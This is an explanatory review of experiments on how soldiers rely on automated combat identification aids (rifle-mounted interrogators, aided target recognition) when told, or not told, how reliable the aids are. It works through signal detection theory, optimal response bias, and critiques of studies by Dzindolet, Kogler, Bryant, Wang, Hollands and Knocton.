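# Experiments on displaying reliability and confidence in automated combat identification aids

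## What a combat identification aid reports and how reliance on it is measured

Combat identification is the task of deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral before acting on it. A combat identification aid is a device or software that helps with that decision by reporting something about the target, but the soldier still decides whether to shoot. No aid is right every time, and some return no identification for many targets. Researchers have therefore run experiments to test whether soldiers rely on an aid by about the right amount if they know how often it is wrong, or how likely it is to be right about the target in view.

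Researchers must define the right amount of reliance before they can measure whether soldiers rely on an aid too much or too little. The right amount depends on what the aid can detect, how well the soldier can see, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Friendly fire and the rifle-mounted aid

Syms (2008) defines friendly fire, or fratricide, as the accidental targeting of friendly forces in combat. *Avoiding Fratricide* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) attributes 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, to fratricide. The Office did not conclude that the problem had grown worse in absolute terms. Total American deaths were very low, which raised the percentage, and fratricide in earlier wars had been undercounted. The Office also found that mechanical malfunction alone explained very few incidents. In almost all incidents, someone deliberately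 aimed at a target they had misidentified, so information at the moment of decision looks like a promising remedy.

One combat identification aid for infantry is the individual combat identification system described in *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant's (2009) summary of a Canadian defence research project. The system has an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on the helmet. The soldier points the rifle at a figure, the interrogator sends a laser query, and the figure's transponder, if there is one, decodes the query and replies. Military aircraft use the same query-and-reply principle on a larger scale, where it is called identification friend or foe (IFF). *Fix combat ID*, a proposal in Armed Forces Journal, gives an idea of what the soldier would see. He looks through the scope and presses a button, and the word "FRIEND" flashes in the crosshairs if tags on the other man's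 helmet or uniform respond. Otherwise the scope displays "UNKNOWN".

A matching reply is good evidence of a friend, since an enemy would need a captured transponder and the current code to produce one. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because the person could be an enemy, a civilian, a soldier from an allied army that never bought the system, or a comrade whose transponder is broken. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that query-and-reply systems identify only friends, and that they bring little benefit until nearly every friendly unit in the theatre carries one.

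An "unknown" report is still informative. Suppose a soldier encounters 200 targets, half of them enemies. No enemy can reply, and a quarter of the friends fail to. The aid then reports 100 enemies and 25 friends as "unknown", so 80 percent of the unknowns are enemies. If half of the friends fail to reply, the unknowns are 100 enemies and 50 friends, and the share of enemies falls to 67 percent. This percentage is the report's *predictive value*, the probability that a target is what the report is taken to indicate, given that the aid has made that report.

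Predictive value depends on the proportion of enemies as much as on the equipment. If the better transponders, which fail for only a quarter of friends, are used where just 20 of the 200 figures are enemies, then 20 enemies and 45 friends come up as "unknown", and the predictive value drops to 31 percent. A soldier who had learned in the first setting to treat "unknown" as "enemy" would mostly be shooting friends in the second.

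### Software that labels every target

Other aids need no cooperation from the target. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, contrasts interrogators, which sort targets into friendly and unknown, with systems that compute a signature from sound, heat, radio emissions and other data. Those systems compare the signature with a library and characterise the target as potentially a friend, a foe or a neutral. Aided target recognition (AiTR) software works similarly. It finds possible targets in sensor images and labels them for a human to judge. It can label every target it finds, using labels that include "enemy", and show a number, such as 86 percent, next to each label.

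In the Bayesian version of the calculation, the software multiplies the prior odds that a target is hostile by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable that evidence would be from an enemy than from a friend. For example, a target might start at even odds and have a heat signature four times as common among enemy vehicles as among friendly ones, and a direction of travel one and a half times as common. The odds that it is hostile are then six to one, which is a confidence of 86 percent. The multiplication is sound only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the target's identity and the list of possible identities is complete.

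Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, shows why that second condition matters with an example of two doctors. One thinks a patient's headaches are 99 percent likely to come from a migraine and 1 percent from a stroke. The other thinks 99 percent allergies and 1 percent stroke. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both allow, so combining their opinions by Bayesian inference makes it certain. Dempster–Shafer theory, a related method that can assign belief to sets of hypotheses, gives the same result. Farrell prefers a third method, the transferable belief model, which does not remove the conflict by rescaling. It assigns 0.01 percent to a stroke and 99.99 percent to something that neither doctor considered. A combat identification aid that used either of the first two methods could therefore display near-certainty in a label that almost none of its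 evidence supports.

Farrell also discusses evidence that the software can no longer assign to a particular target. Suppose the software has linked evidence of hostility to one of two vehicles, and the two then pass so close together that it can no longer tell them apart. The estimates for both must then reflect the uncertainty about which vehicle the evidence belongs to. A confidence figure can therefore change even though the vehicle looks the same as before.

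### Reliability, confidence, trust and reliance

*Aid reliability* is a property of a long run of targets: how often the aid's reports of a given kind are correct. *Per-target confidence* is the aid's own estimate of how likely it is to be right about the target now in view. A simple interrogator offers only the first of these. Every "unknown" looks like every other "unknown", and the most a soldier can know is what share of them turn out to be enemies. (Strictly, "unknown" cannot be wrong, because it makes no claim. Giving it a reliability means counting it as correct when the target is an enemy, and then its reliability is just its predictive value for that particular mix of targets.)

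AiTR software's confidence in a particular identification can differ from its overall reliability. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time overall may report 95 percent confidence for one target and 55 percent for the next. These figures are useful only if they are accurate, so that about 95 of every 100 targets labeled with 95 percent confidence are identified correctly.

Trust is the user's attitude toward the aid, which researchers can ask about in a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the aid's report changes what the user does. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when an automated system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand it completely. But errors depend on whether the soldier shoots, and a soldier can say he trusts the aid and then shoot exactly as he would have without it.

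*Misuse* is relying on an aid too much, and *disuse* is relying on it too little. With a rifle-mounted interrogator, misuse would mean shooting at unknowns as though a missing reply proved they were hostile. Disuse would mean giving the missing reply less weight than it deserves. *Calibrated reliance* lies between the two and means raising or lowering reliance by about the right amount as the aid becomes more or less likely to be right.

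The share of decisions that match the aid's is a poor measure of how much people rely on it. A person who never looks at the aid will still often agree with it, because both are frequently right. To measure reliance from a record of shots, an experimenter needs to separate what people can see from how ready they are to shoot.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory sorts a shooter's decisions into four outcomes. Firing at an enemy is a *hit*, and not firing at one is a *miss*. Firing at a friend is a *false alarm*, and holding fire on one is a *correct rejection*. "Friend" here means anyone the soldier should not shoot, including civilians. Only two rates are needed, the share of enemies fired at (the hit rate) and the share of friends fired at (the false alarm rate), because the misses and correct rejections make up the remainder.

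The theory assumes that everything the soldier sees (uniform, weapon, posture) adds up to a single impression of how hostile the figure looks. Enemies look more hostile on average, but both groups vary and they overlap. The theory represents them as two bell curves of equal width along one line, with friends centred on the left and enemies on the right. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, d′. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the soldier cannot tell the groups apart. At d′ = 1.5, the value in the examples below, he can tell them apart fairly well but makes many mistakes.

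The shooter sets a cutoff somewhere on the line and shoots at whatever looks more hostile than that. With d′ = 1.5 and the cutoff halfway between the two centres, he shoots 77 percent of enemies and 23 percent of friends. Moving the cutoff left raises both percentages and moving it right lowers them, but neither improves his ability to tell enemies from friends.

The position of the cutoff is his *response bias*, or criterion. It can be expressed as β, the height of the enemy curve divided by the height of the friend curve at the cutoff. At the midpoint, the curves are equally high and β is 1. The lower β is, the more readily he shoots. With a β of 0.5, he will shoot even at a figure whose appearance is twice as typical of friends as of enemies, while with a β of 2 he holds fire until the appearance is twice as typical of enemies as of friends.

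An experiment that Bryant summarises shows why two measures are necessary. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were friends, neutrals or enemies. When the briefing had mentioned a general threat, participants were more likely to report that a figure was hostile, but they were not significantly better at detecting real enemies and made marginally more false alarms. The effect was weak, but it looks more like participants needed less evidence to call a figure hostile than like they became better at telling enemies from others.

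### The best criterion after an "unknown"

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best user of a yes-or-no aid keeps two cutoffs and switches between them according to the aid's report. With an interrogator, the cutoff for shooting should be extremely strict after a "friend" reply. If no enemy can ever reply, the soldier should never shoot at a target that does. After "unknown", the soldier should be readier to shoot than without the aid, and the question is how much readier.

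Consider a figure that has just come up as "unknown". Shooting is the better choice if the probability that he is an enemy, times the cost of sparing an enemy, exceeds the probability that he is a friend, times the cost of shooting a friend. Those probabilities have to take in both the "unknown" and the figure's appearance. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is an enemy are the odds given "unknown" alone, multiplied by the ratio of the two curves at his appearance. Rearranging, the soldier should shoot whenever that ratio is larger than

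β = [P(friend | unknown) / P(enemy | unknown)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy]

where P(friend | unknown) is the share of unknowns who are friends. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general form. Its costs are differences: how much worse it is to shoot a friend than to hold fire on him correctly, over how much worse it is to spare an enemy than to hit him. It also gives the conversion from β to a place on the line, ln β / d′, in standard deviations from the midpoint.

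For the aid whose unknowns are enemies 67 percent of the time, β = 0.33/0.67 = 0.49 if the two mistakes are equally bad. The natural logarithm of β is −0.71, and dividing by 1.5 gives −0.47, so the cutoff is 0.47 standard deviations below the midpoint. Because the midpoint is 0.75 from each average, the cutoff is 0.28 above the average friend and 1.22 below the average enemy. Under a normal curve, 89 percent of enemies and 39 percent of friends look more hostile than the cutoff. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

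| Enemies among unknowns | Cost of shooting a friend, relative to sparing an enemy | Best β | Enemies hit | Silent friends shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1 | 0.49 | 89% | 39% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 95% | 57% |
| 67% | 5 | 2.46 | 56% | 9% |
| 80% | 5 | 1.25 | 73% | 18% |

In the second row, with the better aid and equal costs, the ideal shooter fires on more than half of the friends whose transponders fail. He does so because only one unknown in five is a friend and the formula treats shooting a friend as no worse than missing an enemy. Out of 100 unknowns at 67 percent, the ideal shooter hits about 60 enemies and 13 friends with equal costs, but about 37 enemies and 3 friends when shooting a friend counts as five times as bad as missing an enemy.

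These percentages also assume that the soldier sees the unknown targets as clearly as any others. That assumption could easily be wrong in the field, where smoke thick enough to block the laser would also hide a uniform. In that case, d′ among the unknowns would be lower than 1.5, and the error rates would be higher than those in the table.

The formula also applies to AiTR software that reports a confidence for each target. That confidence replaces the predictive value, so each target has its own best criterion. At equal costs, a label of "enemy" with 95 percent confidence gives a β of 0.05, while the same label with 55 percent confidence gives 0.82, which is close to no change. However, the software and the soldier may be relying on the same blurred silhouette. If so, applying the formula unchanged counts that silhouette twice.

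### Observed bias against optimal bias

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands turned this into a measure of reliance in *Selecting methods for the analysis of reliance on automation* (2008), and Bryant summarises the method. The experimenter fixes the share of enemies and the payoffs, so the best criterion for each condition is known in advance. The participants' hit and false alarm rates give the criterion they actually used. Comparing the two shows whether they relied on the aid too much or too little. (The same group used this measure to find that telling people the aid's true reliability led to more appropriate reliance.)

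Suppose a participant shoots 83 percent of the enemies and 30 percent of the friends among the "unknown" targets. These rates correspond to z-scores of 0.95 and −0.52 on the normal distribution. The difference between them is his sensitivity, d′ = 1.48. Subtracting the square of the first from the square of the second and halving the result gives ln β = −0.32, so his β is 0.73. If 67 percent of unknowns are enemies and the two kinds of error are equally serious, he should have used a β of 0.49. His higher β means he demanded more evidence that a target was an enemy than the aid's report warranted, which counts as under-reliance.

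Suppose instead that shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing an enemy. The best β is then 2.46, and the same man, with the same record of shots, is far too ready to fire at unknowns, so what counted as disuse of the aid now looks like misuse. His criterion would be right if shooting a friend were about one and a half times as bad. If it were twice as bad, the best β after an "unknown" would be almost exactly 1. That is also the β expected in an equal-cost analysis from somebody who ignored the aid in an experiment where half of all targets were enemies.

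Appropriate reliance therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is assumed to be, and those harms are hard to judge. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* lists consequences of misidentification beyond casualties: lost morale and trust, excessive caution afterwards, strain on coalitions, and political repercussions. But hesitating is also dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the tank that shoots first has a substantial advantage, so crews generally treat a threatening unknown as hostile unless something suggests otherwise. Pilots defending a large area can do the opposite, because an intruder who gets past them still faces further layers of defence. Experimenters can set the weight of each error by awarding points, but participants may still feel that shooting a comrade is worse than the points imply, and researchers would then mistake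 their reluctance to shoot for distrust of the aid.

Comparisons between two levels of reliability are less exposed to this problem, because the cost ratio multiplies every best β by the same factor and so cancels. When reliability rises from 67 to 80 percent, the best β falls by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25 at equal costs and from 2.46 to 1.25 at five to one. An experimenter can check whether people's β also fell by half without knowing how much they mind shooting a friend, as long as they minded it equally in both conditions.

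A shortfall on that test may have nothing to do with the aid. People adjust their criteria too little in many detection tasks, a tendency called "sluggish beta". *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews evidence from military target detection, industrial inspection and the reading of dental images. In one early experiment, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely to occur. They used different criteria for different cues, but the difference was clearly smaller than optimal. Anyone using a combat identification aid can therefore be expected to under-rely on it somewhat, even a soldier who trusts it completely.

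## Experiments that varied the aid's reliability without displaying it

Users of an aid that reports only "friend" or "unknown" must learn how often it is wrong from a briefing or from experience. Several research teams have varied the reliability of such aids, or made them fail, without displaying the reliability. The information they gave participants beforehand ranged from nothing about accuracy to a percentage before every exercise, which limits what each result can show.

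### Students searching for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Students worked either without an automated aid or with one that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with overall rates of 27 and 13 percent. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), which reviews the study before reporting Kogler's own live-fire experiment, adds that the students did not seem especially sensitive to the aid's reliability. Neither account mentions telling the students how accurate the aid was.

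The gap between 27 and 13 percent does not prove that students relied too much on the aid. Misuse most naturally means the share of the aid's errors that students went along with, and disuse the share of its correct answers that they overrode. Anyone who gives an aid any weight will make more mistakes when it is wrong than when it is right, even someone who uses it perfectly. The table gives the error rates of an ideal user, assuming a d′ of 1.5, soldiers in half of the slides, and two kinds of mistake that are equally bad.

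| Aid correct | Ideal user's errors when the aid is wrong | Ideal user's errors when the aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 1% |
| 75% | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 32% | 15% |

The students' overall rates are closest to the bottom row. If those who had the 90 percent aid were close to the average, they relied on it far too little. At the average rates, a student with that aid would make about 26 mistakes on the 203 slides where it was right and 6 on the 23 where it was wrong. More tellingly, the students seem to have relied on a good aid about as much as on a poor one.

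### Drone operators and a new target identification system

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, wanted a dependable way to raise or lower operators' trust for later research on fatigue. They put 22 qualified US Army drone operators in the Army's own simulator for an hour. The operators' main mission was to search for a high-value target in an area busy with civilians. Their second was to try out a new system that flagged enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave a grid location for each. They had to check each alert with the drone's camera and confirm or deny it before it disappeared.

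The system was 90 percent accurate, with 10 percent false positives, for half of the operators, and 70 percent accurate, with 30 percent false positives, for the other half. Wilson and colleagues say the briefing covered what the system would do and how the operators should respond, but they do not say that it included an accuracy figure.

Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. Based on similar experiments, the researchers had expected a difference of one standard deviation, but they found less than 0.2. However, the pandemic had stopped recruitment at 22 of a planned 34 operators, 11 in each group. With a sample that small, the 95 percent confidence interval around a difference of 0.2 runs from about −0.6 to 1.0, so the results barely rule out the expected difference.

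The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the 90 percent system agreed more strongly that it "analyzes problems consistently" and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. This suggests that they had noticed something about its accuracy. A further analysis found that accuracy made the most difference to trust among the most tired operators, but it divided only 22 people among six combinations of accuracy and fatigue, so the evidence is weak. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how operators used the system, including how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but they report no comparison of that behaviour, so their results do not show whether accuracy affected reliance.

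### Learning an aid's reliability by using it

An operator with no accuracy figure has to estimate one from the alerts he checks, and an estimate from a small number of alerts is often inaccurate. If he checks ten alerts from a system whose alerts are false 30 percent of the time, he has a 15 percent chance of seeing no more than one false alert. If only 10 percent are false, he has a 26 percent chance of seeing two or more. Some operators with the less reliable system will therefore see fewer false alerts than some with the more reliable one.

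Experience with an aid should help users judge its reliability. Yu (2019) manipulated the performance of a simple decision support system and found that users' trust differed at first but came to approximate the system's accuracy after a series of interactions. However, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work in which people often underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids. It suggests that people expect automation to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. Both findings can be true, because people may correctly judge one aid to be better than another and still rate both too low. That is why *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) assesses users' sensitivity to reliability separately from their calibration.

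According to the same paper on decision-making efficiency, an aid that is less than 70 to 75 percent reliable may be worse than no aid. An ideal user would never do worse with an aid than without one, because he could ignore a bad aid. People who do worse with an aid must therefore be relying on it too much or losing time and attention to it.

To learn an aid's reliability by using it, people also have to find out when it was wrong. The drone operators could check by looking at the place the system had flagged, but a rifleman who fires at an "unknown" figure 150 metres away, or lets it pass, may never find out who it was.

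### A tracker that was ten seconds behind

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared two kinds of aid at a simulated checkpoint. One was a box on the rifle whose light turned blue when the user electronically queried a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. The other, known as blue-force tracking, was a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. The 24 participants were either staff of the Canadian defence research agency or students. They saw one figure at a time and aimed and fired with a computer mouse.

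In the first experiment the researchers did not vary the accuracy of either aid. They told participants what the blue light meant but gave no reliability figure. Each person completed one block of trials with the light, one with the tracker and one with no aid. Both aids significantly raised the share of enemies shot and lowered the share of friends shot, and the two did not differ significantly on either measure. These results show the benefit of good information, but the experiment did not test whether people would notice bad information.

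The second experiment delayed the tracker's information. Another 24 people used only the tracker, in four blocks that always came in the same order. The map was live in the first and fourth blocks and ten seconds late in the second and third. The researchers didn't mention the delay in the second block but told participants about it in the third. During the late blocks, the map showed a dot where a walking friend had been ten seconds earlier and none where he now stood.

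Participants shot significantly more friends in both of the late blocks than in either live one, while the share of enemies shot stayed above 90 percent throughout. The warning made no detectable difference (p = 0.82). Tiredness probably didn't cause the increase, because the false alarm rate dropped again once the map was live. Bryant and Smith attribute the increase to a greater readiness to shoot, since they found no significant change in d′. But d′ has to fall if hits hold steady while false alarms rise, so their test may have been too weak to detect the change.

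These results do not show that warnings are useless. The warned block always followed the unwarned one, so participants may already have noticed the delay or settled into a way of using the map that they did not revise. The warning was also hard to act on, because participants would have had to work out where a figure had been ten seconds before, possibly out of sight. The instructions also favoured shooting. The researchers told participants that any enemy who got past might attack an orphanage, because people in pilot studies had been so anxious to avoid killing friends.

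### Live fire with an aid that missed two friends in five

Kogler gave his participants more information than participants in any of these experiments received. Before each scenario, he announced whether the aid was 100 percent reliable, 60 percent reliable or absent, which he decided to do after comments from people in a pilot test. His experiment therefore belongs with those that disclose reliability, although the aid itself did not display it.

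Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. Each scenario had ten enemies in tiger-stripe camouflage and five friends in the standard army pattern, and each target stayed up for three to four seconds or until it was hit. The soldier pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset. Kogler told the soldiers to shoot every threat on sight and to minimise shots at friends and non-combatants. Every soldier completed all nine combinations of three aid conditions and three pairs of goggles, which let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light.

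"60 percent reliable" meant that the aid recognised three of the five friends. It reported the other two, and all ten enemies, as "unknown". No soldier fired at more than two friends in any scenario with this aid, and no soldier fired at a friend with the perfect aid. The friends they fired at were therefore almost certainly ones the aid had reported as "unknown". The table adds up Kogler's counts for individual soldiers on that assumption.

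| Light through goggles | Friends fired at, no aid | Friends fired at, 60% aid | Silent friends fired at, 60% aid | Friends fired at, 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 9 of 24 (38%) | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 0 of 60 |

Even the imperfect aid cut friendly fire by more than half, from 83 friends to 38. Kogler regards the remaining cases, particularly those in the darkest goggles, as consistent with misuse, in which soldiers who could hardly see relied on the aid and shot at friends it had failed to recognise. The soldiers' own reports fit that account. After each scenario they estimated how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid, and the share they gave to eyesight fell from a little over half in the clear goggles to less than a fifth in the darkest. Hearing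 that the aid was 60 rather than 100 percent reliable shifted the balance toward eyesight by only about ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The soldiers' shots, however, look more like disuse of the "unknown" report than misuse of it. Without an aid, the soldiers fired at 46 percent of friends. With the 60 percent aid, they fired at 53 percent of the friends it reported as "unknown". The report made them only slightly readier to shoot, although it was fairly good evidence of an enemy. Ten of every 12 unknowns were enemies, compared with ten of every 15 targets overall, so the ratio of friends to enemies fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The best β after "unknown" was therefore 40 percent of the best β without an aid, however much the soldiers minded shooting a friend. Their actual β fell only from about 0.54 to 0.51. These values are rough, because they pool all the soldiers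 and all the goggles, and some enemies may have dropped out of sight before a soldier could fire.

The figure that Kogler announced may be partly responsible. The aid recognised 60 percent of friends, but that figure was not the predictive value of either report. "Friend" was always right, and "unknown" meant an enemy 83 percent of the time. A soldier who took "60 percent reliable" at face value would have trusted both reports too little. The aid could be so helpful, even though it seemed well below the 70 to 75 percent threshold, because it was right about 13 targets in 15 if "unknown" is counted as correct for an enemy.

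Twelve people are enough to establish an effect as large as the drop from 83 friends to none, especially since each soldier served as his or her own comparison, but too few to show that the aid had no drawbacks. Soldiers failed to engage about 13 percent of enemies without an aid, 9 percent with the perfect one and 12 percent with the imperfect one, and these differences were not significant. The aid did not slow them down either, although each interrogation took 1.9 seconds on average. However, the first shot came after an average of 3.3 seconds, and targets were up for only three or four, so there was little room for a slower shot to be recorded. The soldiers also varied widely. In clear goggles and without an aid, two fired at all five friends and four fired at none.

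Every soldier in Kogler's experiment heard the reliability figure, so the experiment cannot show whether hearing it helped soldiers using the 60 percent aid, misled them or made no difference.

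## Telling participants the aid's reliability before they shoot

In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) included the uninformed group that Kogler's experiment lacked. Their 24 participants did a simulated shooting task with and without an aid. Everyone used the aid at more than one level of reliability, but the researchers told only half of them the level.

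### The Toronto disclosure experiment

The experiment was part of the Canadian defence project that Bryant summarises. The aid simulated the rifle-mounted interrogator. The project's simulator, IMMERSIVE, is a modified version of the computer game *Unreal Tournament*. The participant sees the scene from the viewpoint of an infantry soldier on foot, and the experimenter controls who comes into view.

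Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot to it more appropriately than those who weren't. The researchers judged this by comparing each person's response bias with the best bias for that condition. Participants also had trouble estimating the aid's reliability themselves, which probably explains much of the difference, since people can't adjust to a change in reliability they haven't noticed.

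This is the most direct evidence so far that a reliability figure improves reliance, but it comes from two groups of 12. With groups that small, a simple comparison is statistically significant only if the averages differ by at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Small experiments that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size. The informed group relied on the aid "more appropriately", but it may still have fallen short of the best criterion, as people usually do in detection tasks.

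Another reason for caution is that a researcher who tells participants an aid has become more or less reliable also hints that they should behave differently. A soldier who hears one reliability figure at a briefing and then uses the aid for a month gets no such hint.

The project did not test the finding in the field. Bryant acknowledges that the simulator lacks realism and leaves out much of what surrounds a real decision to shoot. The project had planned a field evaluation of its models of how soldiers identify targets, but the organisers of military exercises were reluctant to change their plans to suit an experiment. The one exercise Bryant explored, in Florida in July 2008, did not allow direct measurement of the relevant human performance, and the project dropped the evaluation.

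### Whether trust links belief to reliance

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands also examined how reliable participants believed the aid to be, how much they trusted its feedback and how much they relied on it. Belief in the aid's reliability correlated with trust, and trust correlated with reliance, but belief did not correlate with reliance. Bryant reports that the researchers interpreted this to mean that believing an aid is reliable leads people to trust it, which in turn leads them to use it.

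If that is right, a designer who wants soldiers to use an aid properly has to influence their trust in it, and giving them a number is only one way to do so. But if belief affects reliance directly, an accurate number may be enough, whatever soldiers feel about the device.

The missing correlation between belief and reliance supports the researchers' interpretation less than it may seem to. If belief affects trust and trust affects reliance, belief should still correlate with reliance, though less strongly. In the simplest case, where the whole effect passes through trust, the expected correlation is the product of the other two, so two correlations of 0.5 would give 0.25. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so an experiment of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.25 only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take more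 than 120 people.

The result is therefore consistent with trust as an intermediary, but also with other explanations. Belief and reliance need not correlate with each other just because each correlates with trust. If both of those correlations are 0.5, the correlation between belief and reliance could be anything from −0.5 to 1. One component of trust could follow beliefs about accuracy while another, such as a general liking for gadgets, affects reliance.

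The direction of cause is uncertain as well, since people may report trusting an aid because they have been relying on it. Telling participants the aid's reliability could also have weakened the correlation between belief and reliance. If the informed participants accepted the stated figure, their beliefs would have varied little from person to person, which would have limited how strongly those beliefs could correlate with reliance.

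A companion experiment is a somewhat better test because the researchers changed the aid and then observed both trust and reliance. They varied how the aid was activated and the form of its feedback to learn whether simulated aids differ from real prototypes in ways that matter to users. Participants' trust changed, but their reliance generally did not.

This result is some evidence against the idea that trust determines reliance, because if it did, a change that affects trust should affect reliance too. The effect on reliance would be smaller than the effect on trust, though, so the experiment may have missed it. Participants may also have trusted the clumsier device less but correctly given its reports the same weight, since how a soldier switches on an aid doesn't affect how often its reports are right. Bryant, however, warns that the change in trust may later influence use.

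The researchers concluded that an aid the soldier activates himself should acknowledge the activation. This matters most when the aid shows nothing for an unidentified target. Without an acknowledgement, the soldier cannot tell whether his query got no reply or he never sent one, and only an unanswered query is evidence about the target.

### Telling people which way the aid is biased

An aid's overall reliability does not show which kind of mistake it tends to make. A detector, like a soldier, has a response bias and may lean toward false alarms or misses. In later Canadian research, participants were told about this bias as well as the aid's reliability.

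Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes one set of studies by the University of Toronto and Canada's defence research agency. A soldier with a modified rifle stands in a room surrounded by screens and looks through a sight that puts yellow boxes around some of the figures in the scene. The boxes simulate an automated target detector, which the researchers bias to pick out friends more readily than enemies. Beforehand, they tell the soldier how reliable the detector is, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely it is to detect a soldier rather than a civilian.

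Hollands, who worked on these studies and the 2009 experiment, told Motherboard that informed participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the detector's bias. He also said participants detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. The article gives no sample sizes or scores. It concludes that the detector helped soldiers shoot better "especially when they were informed", but neither of Hollands's statements supports that, because he attributed the better detection to the detector and only a change in how people identified targets to the information.

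Participants who know about the bias have good reason to identify figures differently. A yellow box indicates only that something is there. But if the detector boxes 80 percent of friends and 40 percent of enemies, and there are equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the boxed figures are friends and three-quarters of the unboxed figures are enemies. Participants who know this can use the box as evidence of identity, while the rest can use it only to find people. Hollands did not say whether informed participants gave the bias the right weight. Their answers would also have moved into line with the bias if they had relied on it too much.

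*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) provides the numbers that the article lacks, although its task did not involve identifying people as friend or enemy. Seventy people from a Canadian university community, with an average age of 20, looked for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. The simulated aid, a form of AiTR, drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Participants clicked on the place where they thought a mine was or on a box labelled "NO MINE".

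Each person completed two blocks of 50 images without the detector and two blocks of 100 images with it. Half the images in every block contained a mine. The researchers set the detector to give few false alarms in one of its blocks and twice as many in the other, and adjusted its misses so that it was right on 83 percent of images in both. They told half the participants which setting was in use. Nobody received feedback on their answers after the training block.

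The table gives the detector's errors at each setting and the predictive values that follow from them.

| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses on 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Correct overall | 83% | 83% |
| Rectangles that marked a real mine | 87% | 79% |
| Images without a rectangle that had no mine | 80% | 88% |

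Participants who did not know the setting were more willing to report a mine when the detector gave more false alarms. Their bias score, which is lower when people are more willing to report mines, fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed participants' score fell from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not a significant change. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.021), so knowing about the false alarms affected behaviour.

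It is harder to tell whether the informed group relied on the detector more appropriately. At the second setting, an ideal user would trust the rectangles less and their absence more. Trusting the rectangles less would lead to fewer mine reports when one appeared, but the second setting also produces more rectangles, so the overall rate of reporting mines would barely change. If the ideal user were as accurate alone as these participants became with practice, made errors independent of the detector's, and considered misses and false alarms equally bad, he would report a mine on about 50 percent of the images at the first setting and 51 percent at the second. A steady bias is therefore close to ideal, but someone who ignored the detector completely would also have one. Distinguishing the two would require scoring images with a rectangle separately from those without.

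Accuracy suggests that the detector helped participants little. They were right on 70 percent of images in the first block without it and 84 percent in the second. With the detector, they were right on 81 percent at the setting with few false alarms and 82 percent at the other, slightly worse than the detector alone. The ideal user described above would have been right about 90 percent of the time at either setting. Participants' sensitivity was significantly lower with the detector at its higher false alarm rate than in the second block without it. Telling them the false alarm rate made no significant difference to sensitivity.

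The informed group trusted the detector more than the uninformed group did (p = 0.040), and this was true at both settings. Trust did not differ significantly between the settings, which is defensible because the detector was equally accurate at both. The informed participants seem to have trusted the detector more because the researchers had been candid about its mistakes.

The wording of the disclosure may also have misled people. The script gave the detector's false alarm rate as 24 or 12 percent of "the trials", depending on the setting, but those are percentages of the images *without* a mine, which were only half of the images. Anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. The printed script also pairs the higher false alarm rate with detecting "fewer" mines, although the detector found 45 of 50 at that setting and 39 at the other.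 This may be a misprint, but if the researchers read it out that way, they told participants that the detector missed more mines at the setting where it missed fewer.

Disclosure brought Hollands's participants closer to the detector's bias in the shooting studies, but it kept the mine hunters studied by Knocton and colleagues from following their detector's bias. The participants were learning different things. The mine hunters already knew that a rectangle meant "mine", so a warning about false alarms gave them a reason to discount it. In the shooting studies, participants could not tell from a box who the figure was until they learned the bias. Describing an aid's errors can therefore increase or reduce agreement with it, and neither change is good in itself.

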